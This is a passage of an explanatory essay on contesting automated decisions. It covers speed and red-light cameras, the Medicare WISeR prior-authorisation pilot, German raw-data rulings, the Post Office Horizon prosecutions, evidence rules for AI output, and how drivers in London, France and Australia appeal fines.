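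The first measured results came in October 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country over the trial's first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that the authorisation requirement caused the drop. For the injections, the effect shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what paperwork the companies wanted.

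*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports raw counts of injections that fell by 7 per cent in the trial states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere, so avoided growth accounts for much of the effect. Some of the effect may come from doctors who never sent a request. The companies earn nothing for those cases, so the payment formula rewards them for receiving and refusing requests for poor treatments, but not for teaching doctors to stop making them.

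The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, because a careful reviewer and a greedy one would both reduce the number of injections. To tell them apart, CMS would have to publish how many refusals its auditors judged wrong in a random sample from each company that includes patients whose doctors never resubmitted.

Congress may end the WISeR trial before that evidence arrives. In May, the GAO decided that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect, rejecting the health department's argument that the notice creating it was only guidance. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans defeated a repeal attempt in a party-line vote in July. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary spending law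 that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Terms to demand in the contract

The safest way to pay a camera vendor is a fixed fee for each day that a camera works and holds a valid calibration certificate, with no cap tied to fines. A company that supplies an AI agent to decide claims should likewise earn the same for an approval as for a refusal. The buyer also needs terms that let it find mistakes and end the contract.

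- **Data ownership.** The public body owns every record, including rejected flags, maintenance logs and software versions, and can read them without the vendor's help. In New York, Verra deleted rejected events after 45 days, and the contract gave the city no right to see the images.
- **Audit rights.** Auditors whom the vendor did not choose can draw random samples of accepted and rejected cases without warning. The vendor has to answer their questions. One of Baltimore's vendors, Brekford, refused to cooperate with the inspector general at all.
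- **Penalties.** The vendor pays for wrong decisions and for missed ones, in a ratio that the public body sets, and the amount follows from the estimated total in the audit sample. It cannot recover the money through charges to the people it accused.
- **No minimum volumes.** The contract promises no number of tickets or refusals. It also leaves the public body free to drop cases, since the Fines and Fees Justice Center found vendors requiring cities to prosecute every ticket. The vendor has no say over camera sites or the length of yellow lights.
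- **Exit.** If a device loses its calibration certificate or its type approval, the official certification that a model may produce evidence, payments and tickets stop the same day. If the vendor cannot restore it within a fixed time, say 30 days, the public body can leave without a fee and take its data with it.

A small town may find that no vendor will accept all of these terms for a contract of only two cameras. Several towns could buy together, or the state could write one contract that covers all of them and also pays for a single team of auditors.

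## Giving people the evidence against them

A driver who gets a wrong ticket may be certain that it is wrong, but "I wasn't going that fast" will not persuade a hearing officer. To test the reading, she needs evidence that the programme holds and she does not:

| Evidence | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs with time stamps | A misread plate, a second car in the detection zone, a speed that is far too high | A speed that is a few mph too high |
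| Calibration and maintenance records | A device with an expired certificate or a history of faults | A sound device that misread one vehicle |
| The rule applied, with the sign plan and threshold | A limit without legal force, a missing sign, a wrong setting | Any mistake in the measurement |
| Raw measurements, from which the device calculated the speed | A stray reflection that distorted this one reading | A correct reading assigned to the wrong car |

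### Checking a speed from two photographs

Suppose a notice accuses a driver of doing 38 mph in a 25 mph zone, where the town issues tickets from 37 mph. It includes two photographs taken 0.50 seconds apart, and the road has white lines painted across it every 5 feet. In the first photograph her front tyre touches one of the lines. In the second it has moved on by three and a half gaps, or 17.5 feet. Her speed was therefore

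17.5 feet ÷ 0.50 seconds = 35 feet per second ≈ 24 mph

At 38 mph the car would have covered almost 28 feet and crossed five more lines.

The hearing officer may reply that the driver has misjudged the position of the tyre. But even with an error of one foot in each photograph and a hundredth of a second in the timing, the highest speed that fits the pictures is 19.5 feet ÷ 0.49 seconds, or about 27 mph. She may have been slightly over the limit, but the reading of 38 is wrong, and the town would not have ticketed her for her true speed.

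This defence depends on details that a programme can easily leave out. If the time stamps show only whole seconds, two photographs stamped one second apart could have been taken anywhere from a fraction of a second to almost two seconds apart, and a car that moved 17.5 feet between them could have been travelling at any speed above about 6 mph. If the vendor crops the pictures to the number plate, the painted lines disappear. The method is also coarse, as the auditors in Baltimore found when they used a version of it, so a driver who was doing 35 mph when the camera recorded 38 would need the raw measurements.

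### The German dispute over raw data

In Germany a national institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), tests each model of speed camera before the police may use it. Courts usually treat measurements by an approved model as a "standardised measuring procedure", meaning one whose conditions and steps are so uniform that the same circumstances should always give the same result. BVerfG (2023), a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, explains that if the operator used a calibrated device according to its manual and approval, the judge can convict after stating the method, the speed and the tolerance subtracted from it. The judge has to investigate the device only when there are concrete signs of an error, and a general complaint that it malfunctioned is not enough. This spares the courts from hiring an expert for each of a vast number of minor cases, but it leaves the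 driver to find signs of an error before the judge has to investigate.

In June 2016, a laser scanner in Friedrichsthal, in the German state of Saarland, recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit, and he faced a €100 fine. To check the measurement, he obtained the data file for his case and hired an expert, who reported that even a rough independent check was impossible. The scanner, a Traffistar S 350 made by Jenoptik, had calculated his speed from many separate distance measurements and had not kept them. Earlier versions of its software had stored the position and time of the first and last measurements, and experts had used these to estimate the speed. The PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, thought such estimates worthless, and the newest version no longer stored the times.

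In July 2019 the state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019), overturned his conviction. It held that the lower courts had violated his rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. By its reasoning, a court may not convict a driver on an uncheckable reading if the device could have stored the data, the data would help to verify the result, and the driver has no other reliable defence. The ruling bound only the courts of Saarland.

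The experts who testified disagreed about whether raw data would help. The PTB had tested the scanner with 21,121 measurements at its reference sites. It pointed out that the device can make 100 or more speed measurements of each car and gives a result only if they agree. It argued that repeating the calculation later would show only that the software could do simple arithmetic, and that anyone with doubts could ask for an official re-inspection of the device. Johannes Priester, an engineer, answered that a re-inspection takes place on another day and in other conditions, so it cannot show what happened when a particular car was measured. He also thought new technical systems might interfere with the scanner in ways no approval test had covered. Andreas Schütze, a professor of measurement technology, added that raw data would show whether the device had rejected an unusual number of measurements.

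The PTB was right that two points give a poor estimate. Suppose each distance is uncertain by 20 centimetres and the scanner follows the car for half a second. An estimate from the first and last points is then uncertain by about 2 km/h, compared with about 0.5 km/h for a line fitted through 100 evenly spaced points. But even the two-point estimate is accurate enough to expose an error of 27 km/h. Priester acknowledged a worse weakness, which is that two points can mislead when the vehicle's position changes. If the laser hits the bumper first and the windscreen last, a false jump of one metre alters the estimate by about 7 km/h. All 100 points would show the jump, which is an argument for storing more data.

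Storage is not a serious obstacle. Recording the time, distance and angle for each of 100 measurements takes about 2.4 kilobytes. For the 5.7 million speed camera notices that New York issued in 2022, that comes to 14 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Even if the sensor's full output were a thousand times larger, it would fit on a few hard disks.

In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2 BvR 1616/18) left the standardised procedure in place but held that drivers can also demand information that the authority holds outside the case file. The court reasoned from "equality of arms", the principle that the defence needs access to evidence that the prosecution can use. Fromm (2021), in *Scope of the right of access to the files*, called the decision extremely significant for accused drivers. To prevent fishing expeditions and delay, the court required drivers to request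 specific information that is connected to the alleged offence and recognisably relevant to the defence.

The Oberlandesgericht Bremen, an appeal court, describes a speeding case that a local court sent back to the authority in 2022 because the driver was still missing several items. These included the device's manual, the sign plan, the operator's training certificate, the data file for the case with the key to open it, and the version number of the evaluation software. The local court did not require the authority to hand over the readings of other cars or a list of the device's components.

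Another driver had complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in July 2020, before it recognised the right of access. He argued that if he was entitled to see the raw data, the authorities should not be free to use a device that deletes them. The court declined to hear his complaint in June 2023. The right it had recognised covered information that an authority possesses, but he was asking the state to preserve or create evidence. The formal reason for the decision was that he had not adequately argued that the constitution required this, though the court also noted that appeal courts almost unanimously rejected his view.

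Germany's chief federal prosecutor had defended the existing practice. He said that the constitution could not require the best possible record, since a more detailed one could always be imagined, and that science had no agreed definition of raw data. Only a few experts could analyse such data, and he feared that disputes over them would overload the courts. The driver's lawyer proposed defining raw data as the sensor's output after the necessary filtering and conversion to digital form, but before any further selection. She added that another model, the ESO 3.0, already made raw data available without the predicted problems.

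The driver's lawyer had her best evidence in the record of the Leivtec XV3, the device that had measured his speed. She told the court that tests after his conviction had revealed errors in that model, and that experts believed raw data would have exposed them earlier. The court did not examine the claim, though it described the XV3's procedure as one that courts had recognised "at the time". If she was right, drivers had been losing their cases because they could not name a fault that the approval tests had also missed.

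The dispute ended in 2026, when the Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, ruled on 2 July that missing raw data do not automatically invalidate a reading, according to AUTO BILD's *Blitzer-Hammer*. Saarland's appeal court applied the ruling in August and declared that the 2019 decision no longer bound the state's courts. Burhoff (2026), a lawyer and former appeal judge, objects in *OWi I* that the real issue was whether a driver can check the measurement, since only that possibility justifies the shortcuts of the standardised procedure, but advises against contesting the point further because it is settled in practice.

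His objection seems right in principle. The state chooses the device, and the device briefly holds the data before discarding them, so keeping them is hardly the same as creating new evidence. Even without a constitutional ruling, though, a public body can choose to buy only cameras that store the data.

German courts have also limited access to data that do exist. Burhoff's October 2026 instalment of *OWi I* reports that Thuringia's constitutional court expects drivers to request outside data early and to go to court if the authority refuses. It also reports that a local court denied a driver a free copy of the software that evaluates the data file, and the right to a file is of little use to a driver who can't open it. According to the November 2026 instalment, a local court in Cologne refused in October to release the whole measurement series, which is all the readings from the same session.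 Releasing the series raises a fair concern about other drivers' privacy, which an authority can address by masking their faces and plates. The series can matter a great deal. A driver caught by Baltimore's camera on Loch Raven Boulevard could point to only one odd reading, but auditors with 26 tickets from that camera could show that it was unreliable.

### Trade secrets and the Houston teachers

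Vendors often refuse to reveal how their software works because competitors could copy it. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) is the leading American case in which such secrecy was challenged on due process grounds. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test scores. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS, the software company behind EVAAS, kept its algorithms and software secret from both the teachers and the district, so neither could recalculate a score.

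Judge Stephen Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. Correcting one teacher's score would have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's. He did not order SAS to disclose anything. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the public body has to stop using it for such decisions, and the company can keep its secret. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

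Whether someone needs to see the secret algorithm depends on what the system measures. Priester and Schütze both told the Saarland court that they could check a speed without Jenoptik's algorithm, by building their own from the raw data. Speed is a physical quantity, and two photographs can be used to measure it again. A teacher's "value added" exists only as what the model calculates from the results of thousands of pupils. The harder a result is to check from outside, the stronger the case for showing the method to an expert bound by confidentiality, or to a judge, as the EU's highest court provided in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

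### Why an explanation is not enough

An institution that uses machine learning may offer people an explanation of the model's output. A common kind is the counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £500 more". Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations can show that a model makes mistakes in some cases similar to a person's, but not that it made one in hers.

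Suppose a bank refuses Ana, who earns £30,000, and tells her it would have accepted her at £30,500. She thinks such a small difference cannot matter. If she is right, the bank would treat two equivalent applicants differently, so one of those decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval at £30,500 rather than her refusal. The paper proves similar results for two other popular methods: LIME, which estimates whether each fact pushed the result up or down, and Anchors, which looks for a set of facts that was enough to produce it.

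The proofs are convincing on their own terms, but how much they matter depends on what Ana has to show. An inconsistency near her case does not justify reversing the decision, but it may well justify a second look, which is all Huang and Grote require of a person's initial evidence. The proofs also concern only whether the model judged the facts correctly. If a counterfactual shows that a rejected applicant would have got an interview had he been white, he does not have to prove he would have been good at the job, because the employer was not entitled to use his race at all.

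Counterfactuals are therefore most useful against discrimination, though even there a person has to receive the right one. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. A counterfactual that changed only one of the two would not reveal the problem. With ten protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test, and an institution that chooses which to disclose can pick one that shows no discrimination.

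Explanations of what would have changed a decision are much less useful for finding wrong data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She knows that her ratio is 30 per cent, so she will spot the error if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40 per cent would have been enough, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Showing her the record would be cheaper and more reliable.

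Explanations can still help someone decide what evidence to send. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to have chronic fatigue. If he learns that his diet affected the result, he can reply that he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The assumption behind the rating, that vegans lack iron, does not fit him.

Both papers propose letting people ask the model their own "what if" questions. A person could enter her correct income and see whether the decision changes. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or infer private information, and they suggest that a case worker help people choose what to ask. They also concede that people who understand a model can game it, and that the already privileged are best placed to do this. Answering questions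 only after a decision, and checking any corrected facts, would reduce that risk.

Freiesleben and colleagues would also tell people how often equally good models disagree about them. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose 100 such models consider Ana's application, and 60 refuse it while 40 approve it. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. In general,

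share of models that are wrong ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

The paper treats such disagreement as possible grounds for reversal, which seems too strong here. The disagreement shows that the refusal partly depended on chance, so a person should look at the file. But it does not show which group of models is wrong, and most of the models agree with the bank. Agreement among the models would also prove little, because 100 models trained on the same bad data can all make the same mistake.

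### What a usable notice contains

The notice that the US federal agencies recommend covers the basic facts of the violation. To let someone test the decision, a notice also needs:

- the legal order or policy behind the decision, its dates, and the threshold and tolerance that the software applied;
- each fact about the person that affected the result and where it came from, laid out so that she can mark any that are wrong;
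- for a camera ticket, at least two uncropped photographs, timed to a hundredth of a second, with the distance between two visible marks on the road;
- the version of the device and software, the date of the last calibration, and any repairs since then;
- a link to the raw measurements, free software that opens them, and a promise to keep them until the last appeal is over;
- examples of evidence that would change the result, such as a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt, and how to send it.

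An AI agent that decides a benefit claim can fill in the same list from its decision record, using the documents it read in place of the photographs. The first page should hold only what most people need. The rest should be available through a link and free on paper. Most drivers will never open the raw data, but an expert working for one of them may find a fault that affects thousands.

The authority can test whether its notices let people spot errors. It could mix 50 tickets it cancelled because of a real error with 50 sound ones, then give the notices and their evidence to people who have never worked on the programme. If they can't tell which tickets are wrong, the drivers who received them probably couldn't either.

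## Who has to prove what

The driver who calculated from two photographs that she was doing 24 mph, when the camera had recorded 38, did a check that was the town's job. An accuser normally has to prove both who broke the law and that the evidence is sound. Camera programmes avoid much of that work because the law often lets them presume that the owner was driving, or makes the owner liable no matter who was, and because courts tend to presume that the camera was accurate. An owner usually knows who had the car but has almost no way to find out whether the camera was working.

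### Was the owner driving?

Suppose, for illustration, that the owner is driving in 80 per cent of violations. That probability is high enough for a civil fine but far too low for a criminal conviction. Court rulings on owner liability largely depend on whether the penalty is civil or criminal.

In *Agomo v. Fenty* (2007), the highest court of the District of Columbia upheld a law that makes a car's owner pay the fine unless she shows that someone else had control of the car. The court treated the fine as civil and thought it rational to presume that owners control their cars. Chicago's ordinance was harsher, because the owner owed $90 even if someone else had been driving, except in cases such as theft. A federal appeals court upheld it in *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009). Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a camera identifies cars more reliably than it identifies drivers, and that if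 owners could escape the fine by blaming a friend or a child, the city could rarely prove them wrong. An owner could also recover the money from whoever had borrowed the car.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004). A Dutch car owner was fined because the driver of his car had failed to give way at a pedestrian crossing, although the owner said he had not been driving. The court found no breach of the presumption of innocence, because the authorities still had to prove the violation and the owner could challenge the fine before a judge with full powers to decide the case.

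In Britain, the driver is liable for speeding, but the car's keeper must say who was driving. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), one keeper had named himself as the driver and was convicted of speeding. The other was fined £750 for refusing to answer. The European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that this did not violate the right to silence. It reasoned that people who keep cars accept certain duties, that the question was narrow, and that a keeper who could not reasonably have found out who was driving had a defence.

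In *Tupper v. City of St. Louis* (2015), by contrast, Missouri's Supreme Court struck down a red-light ordinance that presumed the owner was driving unless she proved otherwise. The court considered the ordinance criminal in nature, so the city had to prove every part of the offence, including who was driving. Chicago's ordinance was harsher on owners, who could not escape liability by naming another driver, but it avoided this problem because the driver's identity was not part of the offence. A legislature can therefore sometimes make owner liability survive a legal challenge by redrafting the law, without making it any fairer to owners.

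Florida's courts are now having the same argument. On 3 March 2026 Judge Steven DeLuca of Broward County dismissed a red-light ticket from the city of Sunrise, Carscoops reported. He called such cases "quasi-criminal", according to WFTV, and required the government to prove the driver's identity beyond reasonable doubt. He said the state's law "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", as quoted by Mid Bay News.

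The order does not bind judges elsewhere in the state, though News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026) discusses what it might mean for other counties. A Pasco County judge had earlier accepted the same argument from a lawyer facing a $158 fine (ABA Journal, *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket*), but Florida's cameras kept running. Drivers' lawsuits over the state's school-bus and school-zone cameras have faced dismissals and delays (LaGrone, *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks*, 2026). In November, however, a judge refused to dismiss a suit over the handling of bus-camera appeals in Hillsborough County (LaGrone, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*, 2026).

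Owner liability seems fair for a small civil fine with no licence points, as long as the owner can avoid it with a signed statement. She probably knows who was driving, and the city can't easily find out. Owner liability is less fair to someone who would have to accuse her own son, or whose car has five regular drivers. Where the penalty includes points or a driving ban, the driver's identity matters too much to presume, and the British method of asking the keeper who was driving is better.

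### What type approval certifies

The second presumption often begins with type approval. A manufacturer submits a camera model, and a testing body compares its readings with those of reference instruments. The approval covers that design with particular software, installed and used under stated conditions. Technicians then calibrate each device. In England, a court may accept a speed camera's reading as evidence only if the government has approved that type of device and the police have met the conditions of the approval.

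Approval simplifies cases because the judge no longer has to ask how radar works. But it covers only the camera model, so it can't show that a crew set up a particular camera at the right angle, or that the reading belongs to the car in the photograph. An authority can also lose an approval after years of issuing penalties, as has happened in England.

A test with no errors still leaves room for wrong readings in use. If none of the 21,121 test measurements of Germany's Traffistar scanner was wrong, the rule of three puts its rate of wrong readings below about one in 7,000. Suppose scanners of this type measure 10 million cars, of which 100,000 are speeding. Up to about 1,400 wrong readings would be consistent with the test result. If all of them showed an innocent driver speeding, they would make up about 1.4 per cent of the flags. The true figure may be far lower, but the test alone cannot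 establish that, and it is weak evidence about conditions that the testers did not try.

### Evidence with no witness

Carmen Goldsmith's red-light ticket in Inglewood, California, rested on photographs and a 12-second video. At her trial, a police investigator who had not been at the junction explained how the system worked. Goldsmith objected that nobody from the vendor, Redflex, had vouched for the images. She also argued that the time and signal data printed on them were hearsay, a statement made outside court, which courts usually exclude because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

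In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), California's Supreme Court rejected both objections. It reasoned that only a person can make a statement, so data that a machine generates by itself are not hearsay. State law also presumes that a printout accurately shows what the computer holds. If a defendant produces evidence that it doesn't, the prosecution must prove that it does, but Goldsmith had offered no such evidence.

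That presumption covers only whether the printout matches what the machine recorded, and the recorded reading may itself be wrong. The ruling allows a court to look at the images, and the driver can still dispute what they show. The hearsay rule protects defendants by giving them a witness to question, but it does not apply to machine output because a machine is not a witness. In practice, the driver loses that protection and needs the maintenance records and raw measurements instead.

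### England's presumption and the Post Office

English law used to require the prosecution to prove that a computer was working. This rule was in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended replacing it with a presumption that computers operate correctly, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, according to LLG (2025), an association of local government lawyers. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, had argued for the change. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on the Post Office's new Horizon accounting system began, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

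The presumption is rebuttable. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, if the accused shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software was working. Showing a possible fault is fairly easy for someone with access to the system's records.

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, had no such access. When Horizon recorded more money than was in the till, the Post Office treated the gap as a real loss and accused many of them of theft or false accounting. A subpostmaster could swear that the figures were wrong, but evidence of a fault was in records such as the log of known errors kept by Fujitsu, the system's supplier. In 2010 Seema Misra went to prison while pregnant, after judges rejected her lawyers' argument that missing Horizon records made a fair trial impossible.

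Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. Until 2019, the Post Office maintained that its Horizon accounting software was robust. That year, a civil court found that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and observed that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by leaving defendants to prove that no money had gone missing. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

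How much the presumption is to blame for this is disputed. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court. Capture, a Post Office program that predates Horizon, gives that argument some support. It also led to convictions that campaigners want overturned. They date from the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, so a formal duty to prove that the computer worked did not prevent them. A signed certificate could satisfy that duty, even if the person signing it had not looked for bugs.

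The Post Office is opposing the first Capture appeal. Lord Beamish, who helped expose the problem, told the House of Lords that there were fewer than 30 such cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By June, an influential group had told the Post Office that the convictions were clearly unsafe (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

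The government's argument still understates the problem with the presumption, which gives prosecutors a reason not to ask for a system's error log. They would have a reason to ask for it if they had to prove that the system works. The two Post Office programs suggest that a burden of proof protects people only if it comes with a duty to disclose the records.

### English reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), opened on 21 January 2025 and closed that April. The ministry was inclined to limit any reform to evidence that software generates and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Speed cameras produce both kinds, since they record the photograph but calculate the speed. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), the ministry named high-volume driving prosecutions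 among the cases that rely on computer evidence. The ministry also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow the courts.

The presumption has not changed since. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)). At the debate in March, Lord Beamish said the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it.

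The work then moved to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes procedure rules for the criminal courts. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved a narrower draft, meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, and sent it for consultation with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft concerned Part 20 of the rules. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, did not amend that part.

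### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

American federal courts require an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid that test by presenting a machine's output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put it. The committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the same test to such output. The first version covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments", according to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*.

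Most public commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and a few thought the rule premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system, or whether unbiased tests could instead show that it was reliable.

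In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and drafted a compromise limited to AI. A party would have to give notice of the evidence and ordinarily provide an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft's note, judges would consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the result, and whether independent evaluators have had access. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its result, a judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can show how the AI was trained and that it is seldom wrong. This exception is sensible because we learn more about an opaque model from a good test on similar cases than from a fluent account of its design.

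The committee planned to hear from technical experts at a meeting on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Even if adopted, the rule would apply in federal courts, while camera tickets go to state courts and local hearing officers.

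### Three ways to divide the burden

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The authority proves reliability in every contested case | The public body, which pays for experts | It drops any case that someone contests |
| Courts presume reliability until the accused raises a specific doubt | The accused, who pays for experts | Faults stay hidden because the authority holds the records |
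| Courts presume reliability only if the authority publishes audit data | The public body and the vendor, which pay for audits and expose their faults | A good average conceals a single bad reading |

Requiring proof every time can cost a city more than it collects in fines. Suppose a city issues 100,000 tickets at $50, owners contest 5 per cent of them, and each hearing needs an engineer who costs $600. The engineers would cost $3 million, out of a possible $5 million in fines. If owners contested 9 per cent, the engineers would cost more than all the fines together. The city would probably start cancelling contested tickets, letting off guilty drivers who knew to complain while innocent drivers who didn't still paid.

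Presuming that a system is reliable until someone raises a specific doubt puts almost no burden on the authority. This works tolerably when the accused can find grounds for doubt herself, as a driver can with two good photographs. Otherwise, she may have to spend $1,000 on an expert to avoid a $50 fine. The same arrangement did far more damage to the subpostmasters, and to Australians who had to disprove welfare debts that a computer had calculated under the Robodebt scheme.

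Making the presumption depend on published audits seems the best of the three for decisions made in bulk. The authority would publish each device's error rate from an independent random sample, along with its faults, repairs and software changes. A device without a current audit would get no presumption, and the authority would have to prove each of its readings. Baltimore's audit contract cost about 40 cents for each ticket the city issued in fiscal 2012. A better audit would cost more, and a small town would need to share one with its neighbours.

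The law would also have to set a maximum error rate, well below what the civil standard of proof would allow. Auditors judged 45 per cent of the sampled tickets from Baltimore's camera on Eastern Avenue to be wrong. Even if the rest were right, a ticket from that camera had only a 55 per cent chance of being correct, which still meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". A hearing officer who had only the camera's reading could therefore have upheld every ticket. A maximum of 1 or 2 per cent would have removed the presumption from that camera.

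An audit shows how a device usually performs, so a driver still needs the file on her own case and the right to raise a specific doubt about it. If she raises one, the authority should have to answer with records from that measurement, because a low average error rate cannot show that her reading was right. For an AI agent, the audit has to cover the version that made the decision and cases like the one in dispute. If the model or its instructions change, the agency would have to test the agent again before a court could presume it reliable.

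## Making the right to challenge usable

Rules about proof help only the people whose cases reach someone who applies them. Authorities in London issued 9,462,185 penalty notices in the year to March 2025, and drivers took 47,935 of them, about one in 200, to the independent tribunal, according to The Independent's *Drivers in London hit by almost 10 million fines over past year*. Most of the other notices were probably correct, but a driver may pay a wrong one because contesting it would cost too much or because she can't get anyone to hear her case.

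### Four places to take a ticket

A London driver who wants to challenge a penalty first writes to the authority that issued it. If the authority refuses to cancel the penalty, the driver has 28 days to appeal to London Tribunals, where an independent adjudicator decides the case. Appealing is free. Adjudicators settle most appeals on paper, but also offer hearings by video, telephone or, on request, in person.

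Adjudicators decided about 43,200 appeals in 2024–25 and allowed 19,625, or 45 per cent, according to London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). In 11,105 of the allowed appeals, the authority had chosen not to contest. When authorities did contest, drivers won about 27 per cent of the time. Many authorities gave no reason for dropping a case, so the driver could not tell whether the authority had found a mistake or had decided that one penalty wasn't worth the work. These totals include parking appeals. For moving-traffic offences such as banned turns, which cameras often detect, the overturn rate was 40 per cent.

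A separate tribunal covers the rest of England and Wales. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes 24 part-time adjudicators, all independent lawyers, whose appointments need the consent of the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. More than 300 authorities jointly fund the tribunal, which should make it hard for any one of them to put pressure on it. The tribunal is also quick, completing a quarter of its cases within 7 days and over 40 per cent within 14, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026).

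For Chicago's red-light tickets in 2007–2013, the contest rate was 4.6 per cent and the overturn rate was 9.6 per cent. London's contest rate is about a ninth of Chicago's, and its overturn rate is more than four times as high. Part of the difference in overturn rates may be due to the independence of London's adjudicators, since Chicago's hearing officers are paid by the city that receives the fine. London's cases are probably also stronger to begin with, because drivers reach the tribunal only after the authority has refused them once, and many give up a discount to get there.

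Queensland sends drivers who challenge a fine to court. One man, fined after a passenger moved a seatbelt under their arm mid-trip, represented himself and won, arguing that it would have been unsafe to keep checking on a passenger while driving on a busy motorway. In neighbouring New South Wales, a woman lost her case despite saying that she had worn her belt correctly. Switzer's *Driver fines are surging thanks to AI-powered safety cameras* describes both cases and reports that other drivers spent hours on hold or struggled to work out whether they had grounds to appeal. Judges are independent, but court is an intimidating place to dispute the position of a seatbelt, and a driver who loses there may also face a substantial bill.

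France requires some drivers to pay a deposit before anyone considers their case. Drivers can object without paying if their car was stolen, their plates were copied, or they were not driving, according to an official answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Drivers who dispute the offence itself must pay the deposit, as ANTAI, the state agency that processes the fines, explains in *Comprendre la chaîne de traitement automatisé des infractions routières* (2024). The Connexion reports that the deposit equals the fixed fine and that the time limit is 45 days.

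An officer of the French prosecution service first examines the challenge and can reject it because the deposit is missing, drop the case, or send it to a police court for a judge to decide, according to another answer to the Assemblée nationale. The deposit stops the fine from rising during the dispute, and the driver gets the deposit back if she wins, according to an older answer to the Assemblée nationale, which put the sum at €135. The deposit costs a driver with savings almost nothing, but it prevents anyone who can't raise €135 from contesting the fine, however good her evidence.

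It is hard to tell from the French statistics how often people dispute an offence, because ANTAI's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) counts challenges together with letters naming another driver. An official answer to the Assemblée nationale during the 2007–2012 parliament mentioned nearly 400 challenges a day to camera fines. If that number has not changed, challenges would amount to about 1 per cent of the 14.1 million camera notices ANTAI sent in 2024.

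### Why it can pay to give in

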